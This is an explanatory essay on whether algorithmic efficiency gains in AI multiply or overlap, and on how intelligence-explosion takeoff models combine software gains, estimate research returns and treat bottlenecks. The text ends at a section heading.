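# Do algorithmic efficiency gains compound or overlap in intelligence explosion models?

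## What it means for efficiency gains to multiply or overlap

Developers improve AI models partly by training them with more computing power ("compute") and partly by getting more out of the compute they already have. The second kind of improvement, called software progress, includes new network designs, better optimizers, cleaner training data and many smaller changes. Algorithmic efficiency, also called software efficiency, measures this progress. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half. Algorithmic efficiency can grow quickly. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

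An overall efficiency gain comes from many separate improvements, so anyone forecasting how far software alone can advance AI has to decide how those improvements combine. Suppose a lab finds one improvement that halves the compute it needs for training, a gain of 2x, and another, tested separately, that cuts the compute to a third, a gain of 3x. Using both gives a gain of 6x if the improvements multiply, and less if they overlap.

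Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use these same two numbers to illustrate the usual assumption, which is that gains multiply and the answer is yes. But the lab might get only 3.5x, because the two improvements partly do the same job. Or it might get 8x, because one of them makes the other work better. (It should never end up below 3x, since a lab that finds its improvements getting in each other's way can drop the weaker one.)

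Whether gains multiply or overlap makes a modest difference with two improvements, but the difference grows as more are added. Ten improvements of 2x each give a total of 1,024x if they multiply in full. If the first gives 2x and each later one multiplies the total by only 1.5, the result is about 77x.

### How to measure a gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit for comparing very different kinds of improvement, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train two models with the same amount of compute, C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

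They devised this for work on post-training. Developers train a large model in stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pretraining, the model spends weeks or months learning from a huge and varied body of data, which produces a "base model". In post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. So a forecast has to combine gains from pretraining and post-training, which is one reason to want a single unit for them.

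A gain measured in this unit depends on both the benchmark and the size of the model. Access to a calculator may be worth an enormous amount of training compute on an arithmetic test and nothing on a reading test, so multiplying a gain on one benchmark by a gain on another gives a number with no clear meaning. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally well define the gain as the compute that the improved method saves while matching the old performance. The two definitions agree if an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, but not if it is worth more in large models than in small ones.

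Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by replacing the single number with a function, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. If f(C) is constant, it is just a single multiplier. Experiments have to determine whether it is constant for real improvements, and the answer turns out to be important, but the arithmetic of overlap is easiest to see when f(C) is constant.

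Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while efficiency on their image task rose 25-fold. They multiplied the two, because researchers had more compute and could also do more with each unit of it, and estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same product and describes an efficiency gain as a leftward shift of the curve that relates training compute to capability. Halving the compute needed for a given performance is therefore equivalent to doubling effective compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute in that field about every nine months.

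Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research labor that a stock of chips supplies when it runs trained AI models as researchers. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for training does not automatically reduce the compute needed to run the model, so a gain in one quantity can't be treated as a gain in the other.

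### Why multiplying means adding logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In doublings (base 2), a 2x gain is 1, a 3x gain is about 1.58, and their combined 6x gain is about 2.58. In orders of magnitude (base 10), the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute is about 5.5, the 25-fold gain in efficiency is about 1.4, and their product, 7.5 million, is about 6.9.

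Forecasters often work directly in orders of magnitude. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates room for roughly 12 orders of magnitude of improvement in software, 6 in chip technology and 5 in chip production on Earth, then adds them to get 23. Adding them assumes that gains of a trillionfold, a millionfold and a hundred-thousandfold multiply in full. That is fairly safe for chips and software, since a lab with twice as many chips can still run the better software on all of them. It is much less obvious that two software improvements multiply in full when they are used in the same training run.

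Two efficiency gains multiply exactly if each one reduces compute by the same fraction with or without the other. The most favorable case is compute that is itself a product of separate factors. Hernandez and Brown, for example, split training compute into the number of passes over the data and the number of operations per pass. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in their study, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 22 × 2 = 44 times less compute in total.

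But that calculation describes one finished network. It doesn't show that one invention could reduce the number of passes and another the operations per pass without either affecting the other's saving. In GoogLeNet, an earlier network in the same study, a single design changed both factors in opposite directions. It needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, for a net gain of 4.3x. Hernandez and Brown warned that efficiency gains "may compose in a hard to predict, non-linear manner".

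### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two improvements substitutes if each is worth less when the other is present, and complements if each is worth more.

Two filters that remove useless text from a training set can be substitutes. The old system needs 100 units of compute to reach some target. Each filter alone saves 50 units, but 40 of those 50 are used on text that both filters would remove, so together they save 60.

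| System | Compute to reach the target | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 1 |
| A alone | 50 | 2 |
| B alone | 50 | 2 |
| Both | 40 | 2.5 |

If the separate gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 4x, but the lab measures 2.5x. The interaction ratio is the measured combined gain divided by the product of the separately measured gains, which here is 2.5/4, or 0.625. A ratio of 1 means that the gains multiply exactly.

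The gains can multiply exactly even if the filters catch some of the same text. If they had shared 25 units instead of 40, the two together would have saved 75 and left 25, for a gain of exactly 4x, because B would have removed half of what A left behind. With less sharing, the combined gain would have been above 4x. So "the gains multiply" is a fairly specific claim about proportions rather than a neutral assumption.

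Davidson and colleagues suspected that post-training improvements aimed at the same task are mostly substitutes. One reason was that many of the individual gains they estimated were above 5x and some were above 20x, so multiplying even a handful together would give an implausibly large total. They said they lacked the data to check this, because few studies reported results for both single improvements and their combination.

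Complements look like this:

| System | Compute to reach the target | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 1 |
| A alone | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| B alone | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| Both | 33.3 | 3 |

Here, multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 1.44x, but the lab gets 3x, so the interaction ratio is about 2.1. Anyone who tested A and B one at a time would have thought both were minor.

Some parts of real networks depend on each other. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train ShuffleNet, an efficient image network, without batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. The network did not learn at all, though they suspected that careful initialization might have rescued it. By that test, batch normalization's efficiency gain is infinite, which can't be a sensible estimate of its contribution to the field. In a milder case from Gundlach and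 colleagues, the optimizer Adam makes training more efficient for Transformers, the design behind today's language models, but most of the best LSTMs, an older kind of language network, used other optimizers.

### Adding one part or removing one part

Testing every combination of ten improvements would require building 1,024 systems, which nobody does in practice. Most studies instead vary one improvement at a time. They either add each improvement alone to the old system or remove each one from the finished system (an ablation). If gains multiplied exactly, both methods would give the same result. When they don't, the two methods are wrong in opposite directions.

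Adding each filter alone to the old system doubles efficiency. Multiplying those gains gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is higher than the actual combined gain of 2.5 because it counts the shared saving twice. Removing either filter from the finished system lowers efficiency from 2.5 to 2, so each filter appears to be worth 2.5/2 = 1.25. Multiplying those gains gives 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, which is too low because the remaining filter still provides the shared saving, so neither measurement counts it.

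For the complements, the errors are reversed. Adding each part on its own and multiplying the gains gives 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, far below the true gain of 3. Removing either part from the finished system lowers efficiency from 3 to 1.2, a factor of 2.5, and multiplying those factors gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, more than double the true gain. Each removal eliminates the benefit that the parts have only in combination, so multiplying the two factors counts that benefit twice.

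A little algebra shows how tightly the two errors are linked. Write *a* and *b* for the gains of the parts alone, *T* for the true combined gain and *I* = *T*/(*ab*) for the interaction ratio. Then

- adding one at a time gives *ab* = *T*/*I*;
- removing one at a time gives (*T*/*b*) × (*T*/*a*) = *T* × *I*.

One estimate is off by a factor of *I* and the other by its inverse, so the square root of their product is the true value. In the two examples, the square root of 4 × 1.5625 is 2.5, and the square root of 1.44 × 6.25 is 3. This works in general only for two parts. With three or more, a part's value depends on which of the others are already in place, and the two estimates don't cover most of those cases.

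An interaction ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the separate gains came from adding parts or removing them. The filters have a ratio of 0.625 when the gains come from additions, but 2.5/1.56, or 1.6, when they come from removals. The complements have a ratio of 0.48 with removals. **A ratio below 1 suggests overlap if the researchers added parts to an old system, but complements if they removed parts from a new one.**

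Gundlach and colleagues used ablations of a small Transformer to predict a combined gain, then measured a smaller one. They offer an analogy from cars. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't fit the engine. Judged by that swap, the modern engine looks like a huge advance. The modern gearbox would too, and multiplying such advances together would overstate how much cars have improved. Gundlach and colleagues call their result "sub-multiplicative", which correctly describes the arithmetic, but their analogy relies on parts that need each other, not parts that do the same job.

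### Gains measured in sequence

A third way to measure is to add A to the old system, then add B to the system that already has A, and compare each step with the one just before it. The product of the gains measured this way always equals the total gain. For the filters, A cuts compute from 100 to 50, a gain of 2x, and B cuts it from 50 to 40, a gain of 1.25x, for a total of 2.5x. For the complements, the gains are 1.2x and 2.5x, for a total of 3x.

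The two gains multiply to the total because the 50 cancels, whatever its value: (100/50) × (50/40) = 100/40. Gains measured one after another on the same system always multiply this way, however much the improvements overlap, so a record of such gains gives no evidence that the improvements are independent. Overlap makes the later gains smaller. B was worth 2x on the old system but is worth only 1.25x after A. Had the lab found B first, A would have shown the smaller gain, so how much B contributed depends on the order in which the improvements were made.

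The image networks that Hernandez and Brown tested are one such sequence. At AlexNet's level of accuracy, the successive record holders were 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and 44 times as efficient as AlexNet. The gains over the previous record holder were therefore about 4.3x, 2.6x, 1.9x, 1.2x and 1.8x, which multiply to 44 by construction. These gains mostly shrink, which could mean that the ideas overlap, that the later ideas were smaller, or that the later designers had a different goal. Hernandez and Brown note that designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level with little compute. We can't tell these explanations apart from the sequence alone, only by testing a later idea on the early system.

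Later steps can also be larger. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Based on human raters' preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 30x from the fine-tuning and a further gain of more than 130x from the reinforcement learning, and multiplied them to get more than 3,900x. Multiplying is valid here because the fine-tuned model was the baseline for the second estimate. But they consider 3,900x an overly optimistic measure of progress, since reinforcement learning had optimized the model for exactly those preferences.

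The cancellation requires every step to use the same performance target. In the notation of Gundlach and colleagues, f is the gain function for the first improvement and g is the function for the next one, measured on top of it. The combined gain at compute C is f(C) × g(C/f(C)). The second function takes the reduced compute as its input because that is what the improved system needs to reach the target. This makes no difference if the gain functions are constant, but if gains grow with scale, the product of a gain from a small experiment and a gain from a large one may not equal the total at either size.

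A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers, each measured against its own old baseline, may count the same saving several times. Extrapolating from a long cumulative record avoids this problem because the record already includes past overlap, so applying a further discount for that overlap would be a mistake. It is still uncertain whether the next gains will be as large as the last ones.

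### The other meaning of "compound"

Davidson and colleagues use "compound" to mean that efficiency gains build on one another, but people also say that AI progress compounds when better AI speeds up AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software while computing hardware stays fixed. AI systems research ways to improve AI software, and the improved software yields more or better AI researchers on the same chips. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes the explosive case as one in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

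Either kind of compounding can occur without the other. Human researchers could spend decades finding improvements that multiply perfectly, with no AI involved in the research and no acceleration. AI researchers could speed up progress even on improvements that overlap heavily, if research effort grew fast enough to offset the shrinking gains. According to Forethought, the loop as a whole accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output. Overlap makes this condition harder to meet because it reduces the efficiency gained from a given amount of research, which is known in takeoff models as the returns to software research.

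## How takeoff models combine software gains

Takeoff models are equations for how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Most of them hold all software in one number, A, which stands for algorithmic efficiency, so they have no separate gains to combine. One equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, gives the speed at which research raises A:

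dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Tadepalli uses the same law, as do *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

R is research effort, meaning the researchers (human or AI) and, in some versions, the compute for their experiments. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. With λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder progress gets as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, R^λ / A^β. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

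β includes any overlap between improvements. Suppose a fixed team finds ten ideas a year. If each idea multiplies efficiency by the same factor, A grows exponentially and β is 0. If each idea instead adds the same absolute amount to A, β is 1, because an idea that adds 1 doubles efficiency when A = 1 but raises it by only 1% when A = 100. Ideas can also become harder to find, which raises β too, so a forecaster can't tell from β alone how much of it is due to overlap.

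### When AI does the research

If AI takes over the research and R is proportional to A, doubling software efficiency doubles the research labor that the same chips supply. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Modelers usually state this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to software research. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the acceleration lasts only as long as r stays above 1.

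The ratio r is convenient because a forecaster can estimate it without knowing λ or β. If software and research effort grow at steady rates g_A and g_R, then R^λ / A^β must stay constant, so λ × g_R = β × g_A and r = g_A / g_R. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define r equivalently by saying that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. They estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty in each. Chan and colleagues report the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9.

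This result depends heavily on the assumption that R is proportional to A. Cunningham and colleagues split that relationship into two links, from efficiency to AI capability and from capability to research effort, and give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Progress then accelerates if the product of r and the two elasticities is above 1. For example, with r = 1.5 and both elasticities at 0.8, the product is 0.96, so progress slows even though r is well above 1.

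In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether r would be above 1 once AI has fully automated AI research. To estimate r, they compare how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research inputs grew. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4, so they consider acceleration plausible. But r alone doesn't determine how fast progress would become or when it would stop.

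Davidson and Houlden's simulation models research effort R as a combination of cognitive labor L and compute for experiments C, with R = L^α × C^(1−α). AI supplies the labor, so L is proportional to A, while C stays fixed. R is therefore proportional to A^α rather than to A, and the returns become λα/β. Their middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give returns of 1.2. If experiments needed no compute (α = 1), the same λ and β would give 2.4.

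The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. At the middle values, this factor is about 0.97, so each doubling takes roughly 3% less time than the last. The results depend mostly on three parameters.

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software progress becomes when AI replaces the human researchers. In the scenario, 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, replace each human. The equations give a speed-up of about 15x for that (2.8x from the extra researchers and 5.5x from the extra speed). After comparing this with other estimates, Davidson and Houlden settled on 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x.
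- **The returns to software research** range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software** is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency.

In the simulation, the returns (r) fall by the same amount with each doubling and reach zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after a little under two of them, and most of the remaining improvement comes at a slowing pace. This decline is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction.

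### Where the multiplication comes in

Anyone choosing numbers for these models has to consider separate gains again. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. They multiply these to get 11.25 and round down to tenfold growth per year. A decade at that rate would give ten billion times as much effective compute.

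Multiplying hardware gains by software gains is reasonable. The 3x annual software gain is how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell across a whole field. Genewein and colleagues attribute it mostly to many small changes that "stack up", but they don't calculate it by multiplying those changes together, so overlap among the changes can't inflate the figure. Uncertainty about the rate is a bigger problem. They also cite an estimate of 6x a year, and using 6 instead of 3 would raise the ten-year total about a thousandfold.

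Davidson and Houlden multiply separate improvements when they estimate how much more efficient algorithms can become before reaching their limits. They guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more training compute than a human uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways AI learning could become more efficient than human learning.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Low | High |
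|---|---|---|
| Much more data than one lifetime provides | 10x | 100,000x |
| Data relevant to the job | 3x | 10x |
| Better-quality data | 3x | 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x | 100x |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3x | 10x |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3x | 30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x | 10x |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000x and the high ones to about 90 trillion, which gives their range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They thought 14 seemed extremely high and saw some risk of double counting, so they lowered it to 10. This divides the high estimate by 10,000, partly to allow for overlap, but the calculation doesn't determine the size of that cut.

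Some of the rows look like substitutes. If every example in a training set were 300 times as instructive, 100,000 times as many examples would presumably matter less. The same reasoning applies to the low end, which stayed at 4. The total affects how long acceleration lasts, since r falls more slowly when the limit is further away. With a starting value of 1.2, r stays above 1 for one order of magnitude if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and for about 2.7 if it is 16 away.

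*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. This prevents data improvements from being counted twice, but the model can't represent a lab that runs short of data while its algorithms keep improving. Eli Lifland, a co-author, guesses that modeling data would lengthen the forecast timelines a bit.

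The model's condition for acceleration resembles the λ/β condition, except that the benefit comes mainly through "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the fastest scenarios, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without better coding or more compute.

### Training and inference efficiency

A small model that performs as well as a large one takes less compute both to train and to run (inference). Multiplying a gain in training efficiency by a gain in inference efficiency may therefore count the same improvement twice.

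Gains in training efficiency also reduce the compute needed to run a model, by an amount that depends on how developers size their models. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, which comes from a 2022 study of language models, developers increase both in equal proportion. An improvement that cuts training compute to a quarter then lets them halve both, and the smaller model takes half as much compute to run. If the entire saving came from model size, the model would take a quarter as much compute to run. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate that a 4x gain in training efficiency brings a 2x to 4x gain in inference efficiency.

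Some other techniques reduce only the resources needed to run a model. A developer can remove parameters from a trained model, store its numbers at lower precision, or reuse results it has already computed. Multiplying these savings by a training gain makes more sense because the training gain does not already include them, although two methods of shrinking the same trained model may still overlap.

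A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train the same model with half the compute or a better model with the same compute. Counting the full gain toward both would be another form of double counting. Davidson and Houlden deal with this by estimating how many doublings in the number of AI copies would be as useful as the better model that a 2x training gain makes possible. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and they use 2. An appendix to their paper leaves out capability and counts only the gain from running AIs with less compute, which gives an r of about 1 to 2 before adjusting for fixed compute. They treat this as an alternative calculation and don't multiply the two results.

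Genewein and colleagues also mostly keep training and inference efficiency separate. To estimate how fast the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls, they combine a 1.5x annual improvement in hardware with a 3x improvement in inference efficiency and get at least 4x a year, without using the training figure. They are looser when they say that ten billion times the effective compute would be enough to replace every copy running today with more copies than there are people, because that total comes from training efficiency. Using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency makes little difference here only because they estimate both rates at about 3x.

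Tadepalli's model needs an estimate of inference efficiency. The main estimate, about 3.2x a year, comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark, excluding gains from better hardware. Because it covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5x a year. Pooling treats training and inference efficiency as two imperfect measurements of one quantity, so it roughly averages them instead of multiplying them as separate gains.

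### Estimating r from the whole system or from its parts

A forecaster has to correct r for overlap if it was calculated by multiplying separately measured gains, but not if it was measured on the whole system. Suppose a lab doubles its cumulative research effort and finds two improvements. Each one alone makes the old system 1.5 times as efficient, and together they make it 1.8 times as efficient. Someone who compares the whole system before and after sees 0.85 doublings of efficiency (the base-2 logarithm of 1.8) for one doubling of effort, so r is 0.85 and progress would fade. Someone who multiplies the separate gains gets 2.25x, or 1.17 doublings, and predicts acceleration.

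The whole-system estimate measures cumulative progress, so it already includes past overlap between improvements and doesn't require listing them or knowing how they interacted. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this approach. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they calculate by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by share of spending. One measure of efficiency they suggest is the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its pretraining objective. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

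Tadepalli also divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labor, using continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the improvements had overlapped less, efficiency would have grown faster and r would have been higher.

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of 1.2 mixes the two methods. They begin with a whole-system figure and then adjust it.

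| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Growth of training efficiency in computer vision, relative to growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also gives more capable AI (×2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements add to pretraining ones (×1.45) | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (×9/16) | about 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 (−0.5) | about 1.2 |

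The starting figure of 1.4 already reflects any overlap between gains in computer vision. Doubling it to 2.8 only converts units, from training efficiency to equivalent copies. But the factor of 1.45 for post-training combines separate gains. Since r counts doublings, multiplying it by 1.45 means post-training contributes 0.45 of a doubling for every doubling from pretraining. Adding doublings this way is correct only if the two gains multiply in full, or if 1.45 already includes a reduction for overlap.

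Davidson and Houlden say that post-training may run into strong diminishing returns when the base model stays the same. Leaving out the 1.45 factor and keeping the other steps in proportion lowers the final value to about 0.83. Halving the bonus, which reduces the factor to 1.225, gives almost exactly 1.

Leaving post-training out isn't cautious either, because labs now spend a good deal of their effort on it, and a forecaster who counts that effort but only the gains from pretraining will get an r that is too low. Measuring the whole development process would avoid this problem, but the measurements disagree. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of efficiency gains from pretraining alone, 3x a year, and two for the whole process, 3.5x and 10x a year. For the same growth in research effort, using the whole-process estimate instead of the pretraining one would multiply r by 1.14 if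 3.5x is right and by 2.1 if 10x is right. The 1.45 falls between these, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

A whole-system estimate of r can still overstate future r if the easy, independent improvements are gone and the remaining ones mostly overlap. Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this with their last adjustment, which lowers r as software approaches its limits.

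### Software with two parts

A single A also hides the possibility that AI will be much better at improving some parts of software than others. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two sub-algorithms, with efficiencies A1 and A2, and suppose that AI directly helps with only the second. If building a model requires two processes and their compute costs add, overall efficiency is

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

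The formula follows from defining efficiency as the inverse of compute. For example, one process could generate synthetic training data and the other could train a model on it. The lab has to run both, so the total compute is the sum of 1/A1 and 1/A2.

Let both efficiencies start at 1. The total cost is 2 and A is 0.5. Now AI improves A2 100-fold and leaves A1 alone. The cost falls to 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and A rises to 0.99, which is a gain of 1.98x. A hundredfold improvement in half of the system has not quite doubled the efficiency of the whole. Even an infinite improvement in A2 would only have doubled it. (Programmers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from speeding up one part of it.)

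| A2 | Total cost | Gain for the whole system | Share of cost still due to process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1x | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33x | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.82x | 9% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.98x | 1% |

The last column is also the elasticity of A with respect to A2. A further 1% improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.01% by the end. Improving A2 raises overall efficiency, which makes AI more capable and so speeds up further research on A2. This feedback loop weakens as the elasticity falls. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for acceleration for a while and then stalls, unless AI also starts to speed up work on the other process.

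A spurt can still be large. Suppose process 2 initially uses 99 of 100 units of resources. Making it 99 times as efficient cuts the total to 2 units, a 50-fold gain, at which point the other process accounts for half the total. Partway through, such a spurt would look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

A spurt can also end when little room for improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. If kernels use 50% of what the hardware can deliver, better ones can at most double efficiency, however many AI systems work on them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in reducing the cost of inference, and less in designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes more.

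This model departs from simple multiplication because improvements to different processes complement each other rather than overlap. Improving either process 100-fold gives an overall gain of 1.98x, so multiplying the two gains predicts 3.9x. Improving both gives 100x. The interaction ratio is about 25, and by that measure the improvements are strong complements, since each removes the bottleneck limiting the other. Multiplication predicts far too much, however, if one multiplies the improvements to the components (100 × 100 = 10,000x) instead of the gains to the whole system.

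Two improvements to the *same* process behave like substitutes. Suppose the 100-fold gain in A2 came from two independent tenfold improvements. Either one alone makes the whole system 1.82 times as efficient, and both together make it 1.98 times as efficient, for an interaction ratio of 0.6. Whichever the lab adds second appears to give only a 1.09x gain. The improvements don't duplicate each other, and their gains multiply fully within A2, but a lab that measured only the whole system's efficiency could easily conclude that they overlap.

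### Efficiency and capability as separate variables

Tadepalli also separates two kinds of software progress, but by what they contribute to research. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work on those tasks one unit of compute supplies. When an AI gets better at tasks it can already do, Eth and Davidson count it as more capable, while Tadepalli counts it as more efficient. Each improvement in an AI's performance on a task therefore counts as either capability or efficiency in Tadepalli's model, but not both.

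Both variables depend on a general level of AI technology, A, which follows the same law of motion as before. When A doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by a factor of 2^μ. The number of humans and the number of chips stay fixed.

Two ceilings then limit the research output R. One is the combined labor of the humans and the AI systems. The human part is constant and the AI part grows like A^η, so in the long run this ceiling grows like A^η.

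The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only humans can do. Research tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage on another. Even with unlimited AI labor, output depends on how many people work on each remaining human-only task. If every task were needed in fixed proportion, halving the human-only share would double the ceiling, because each remaining task would get twice as many people. If tasks can replace each other to some extent, the ceiling rises faster as that share shrinks. The ceiling is proportional to the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1−σ), where σ is the ease of substitution between tasks (0 means none, and the model requires it to be below 1). The ceiling therefore grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)).

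Research output has to stay below both ceilings, so over time it grows with the smaller of the two exponents. Putting that into the growth rate R^λ / A^β gives two separate conditions for sustained acceleration:

- λη/β must be above 1, which Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns;
- λμ/((1−σ)β) must be above 1, the capability returns.

The smaller of these numbers replaces r. If η is 1 and μ/(1−σ) is 0.5, a 1,024-fold rise in A increases the supply of AI labor 1,024-fold but raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output only 32-fold. Multiplying the two increases would overstate the gain as almost 33,000-fold.

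Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do take up a growing share of the effective cost of research until they limit how fast it can go. When manufacturing gets cheaper, services that are hard to automate limit economic growth in the same way. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to growth in the number of AI researchers, which is needed to keep up as ideas become harder to find. On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability returns are 3.45 and efficiency returns are 1.07, so efficiency limits the rate of progress.

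Tadepalli assumes that the exponents stay constant and that general progress in A drives both variables at fixed relative rates. A real lab might respond to a shortage of cheap AI labor by moving researchers from capability to efficiency, which would narrow the gap. The model cannot represent this shift.

### Comparing the product, the sum and the minimum

The models use three ways of combining two parts of software: multiplying their efficiencies, adding their costs, and taking the smaller of the two. (In Tadepalli's case the minimum applies to growth exponents and only in the long run, but the simple version is easier to compare.) If both parts start at the same level, the gains for the whole system are:

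| Improvement in the two parts | Product | Added costs | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x and none | 100x | 1.98x | 1x |
| 10x and 10x | 100x | 10x | 10x |
| 100x and 10x | 1,000x | 18x | 10x |
| 100x and 100x | 10,000x | 100x | 100x |

If the two parts start with equal costs, the overall gain from adding costs lies between the minimum of the two gains and twice that minimum. Adding costs is therefore a softer version of taking the minimum, and in both cases the slower-improving part determines the long-run growth rate. Under a product, overall growth is the sum of the two parts' growth rates, whereas under added costs it is their average, weighted by each part's share of the total cost. The weight shifts over time toward the part that improves more slowly.

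How a model combines software gains can decide whether r, the number of times overall efficiency doubles when research doubles, is above 1. Suppose software has two parts, and doubling the research on each gives 0.6 doublings of that part's efficiency. If the model multiplies the parts' efficiencies, doubling all research gives 1.2 doublings of overall efficiency, and progress accelerates. If it adds their costs or takes the minimum of their efficiencies, the result is 0.6, and progress slows. Moving researchers to whichever part is behind can prevent a stall, but it doesn't raise r to 1.2, because even when both parts improve at the same rate, overall efficiency improves only at that rate.

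Each form fits some real cases. Gains from a network design that needs fewer operations and a kernel that performs each operation faster come close to a product, since total computing time is the number of operations times the time each takes. Generating data and training on it are separate processes, so their computing times add. Steps that only humans can perform are close to a minimum if other work can't replace them. A training pipeline can contain all of these, with multiplication inside each process and addition across processes. The overall gain from an improvement then depends on how much of the total computing time the improved process still accounts for.

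Splitting software into parts in these ways accounts for bottlenecks, but not for improvements that do the same job, such as two text filters that remove some of the same text. In all of these models, β still has to cover this redundancy, along with everything else that makes research harder as it advances.

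## What the economics of research says about overlapping ideas

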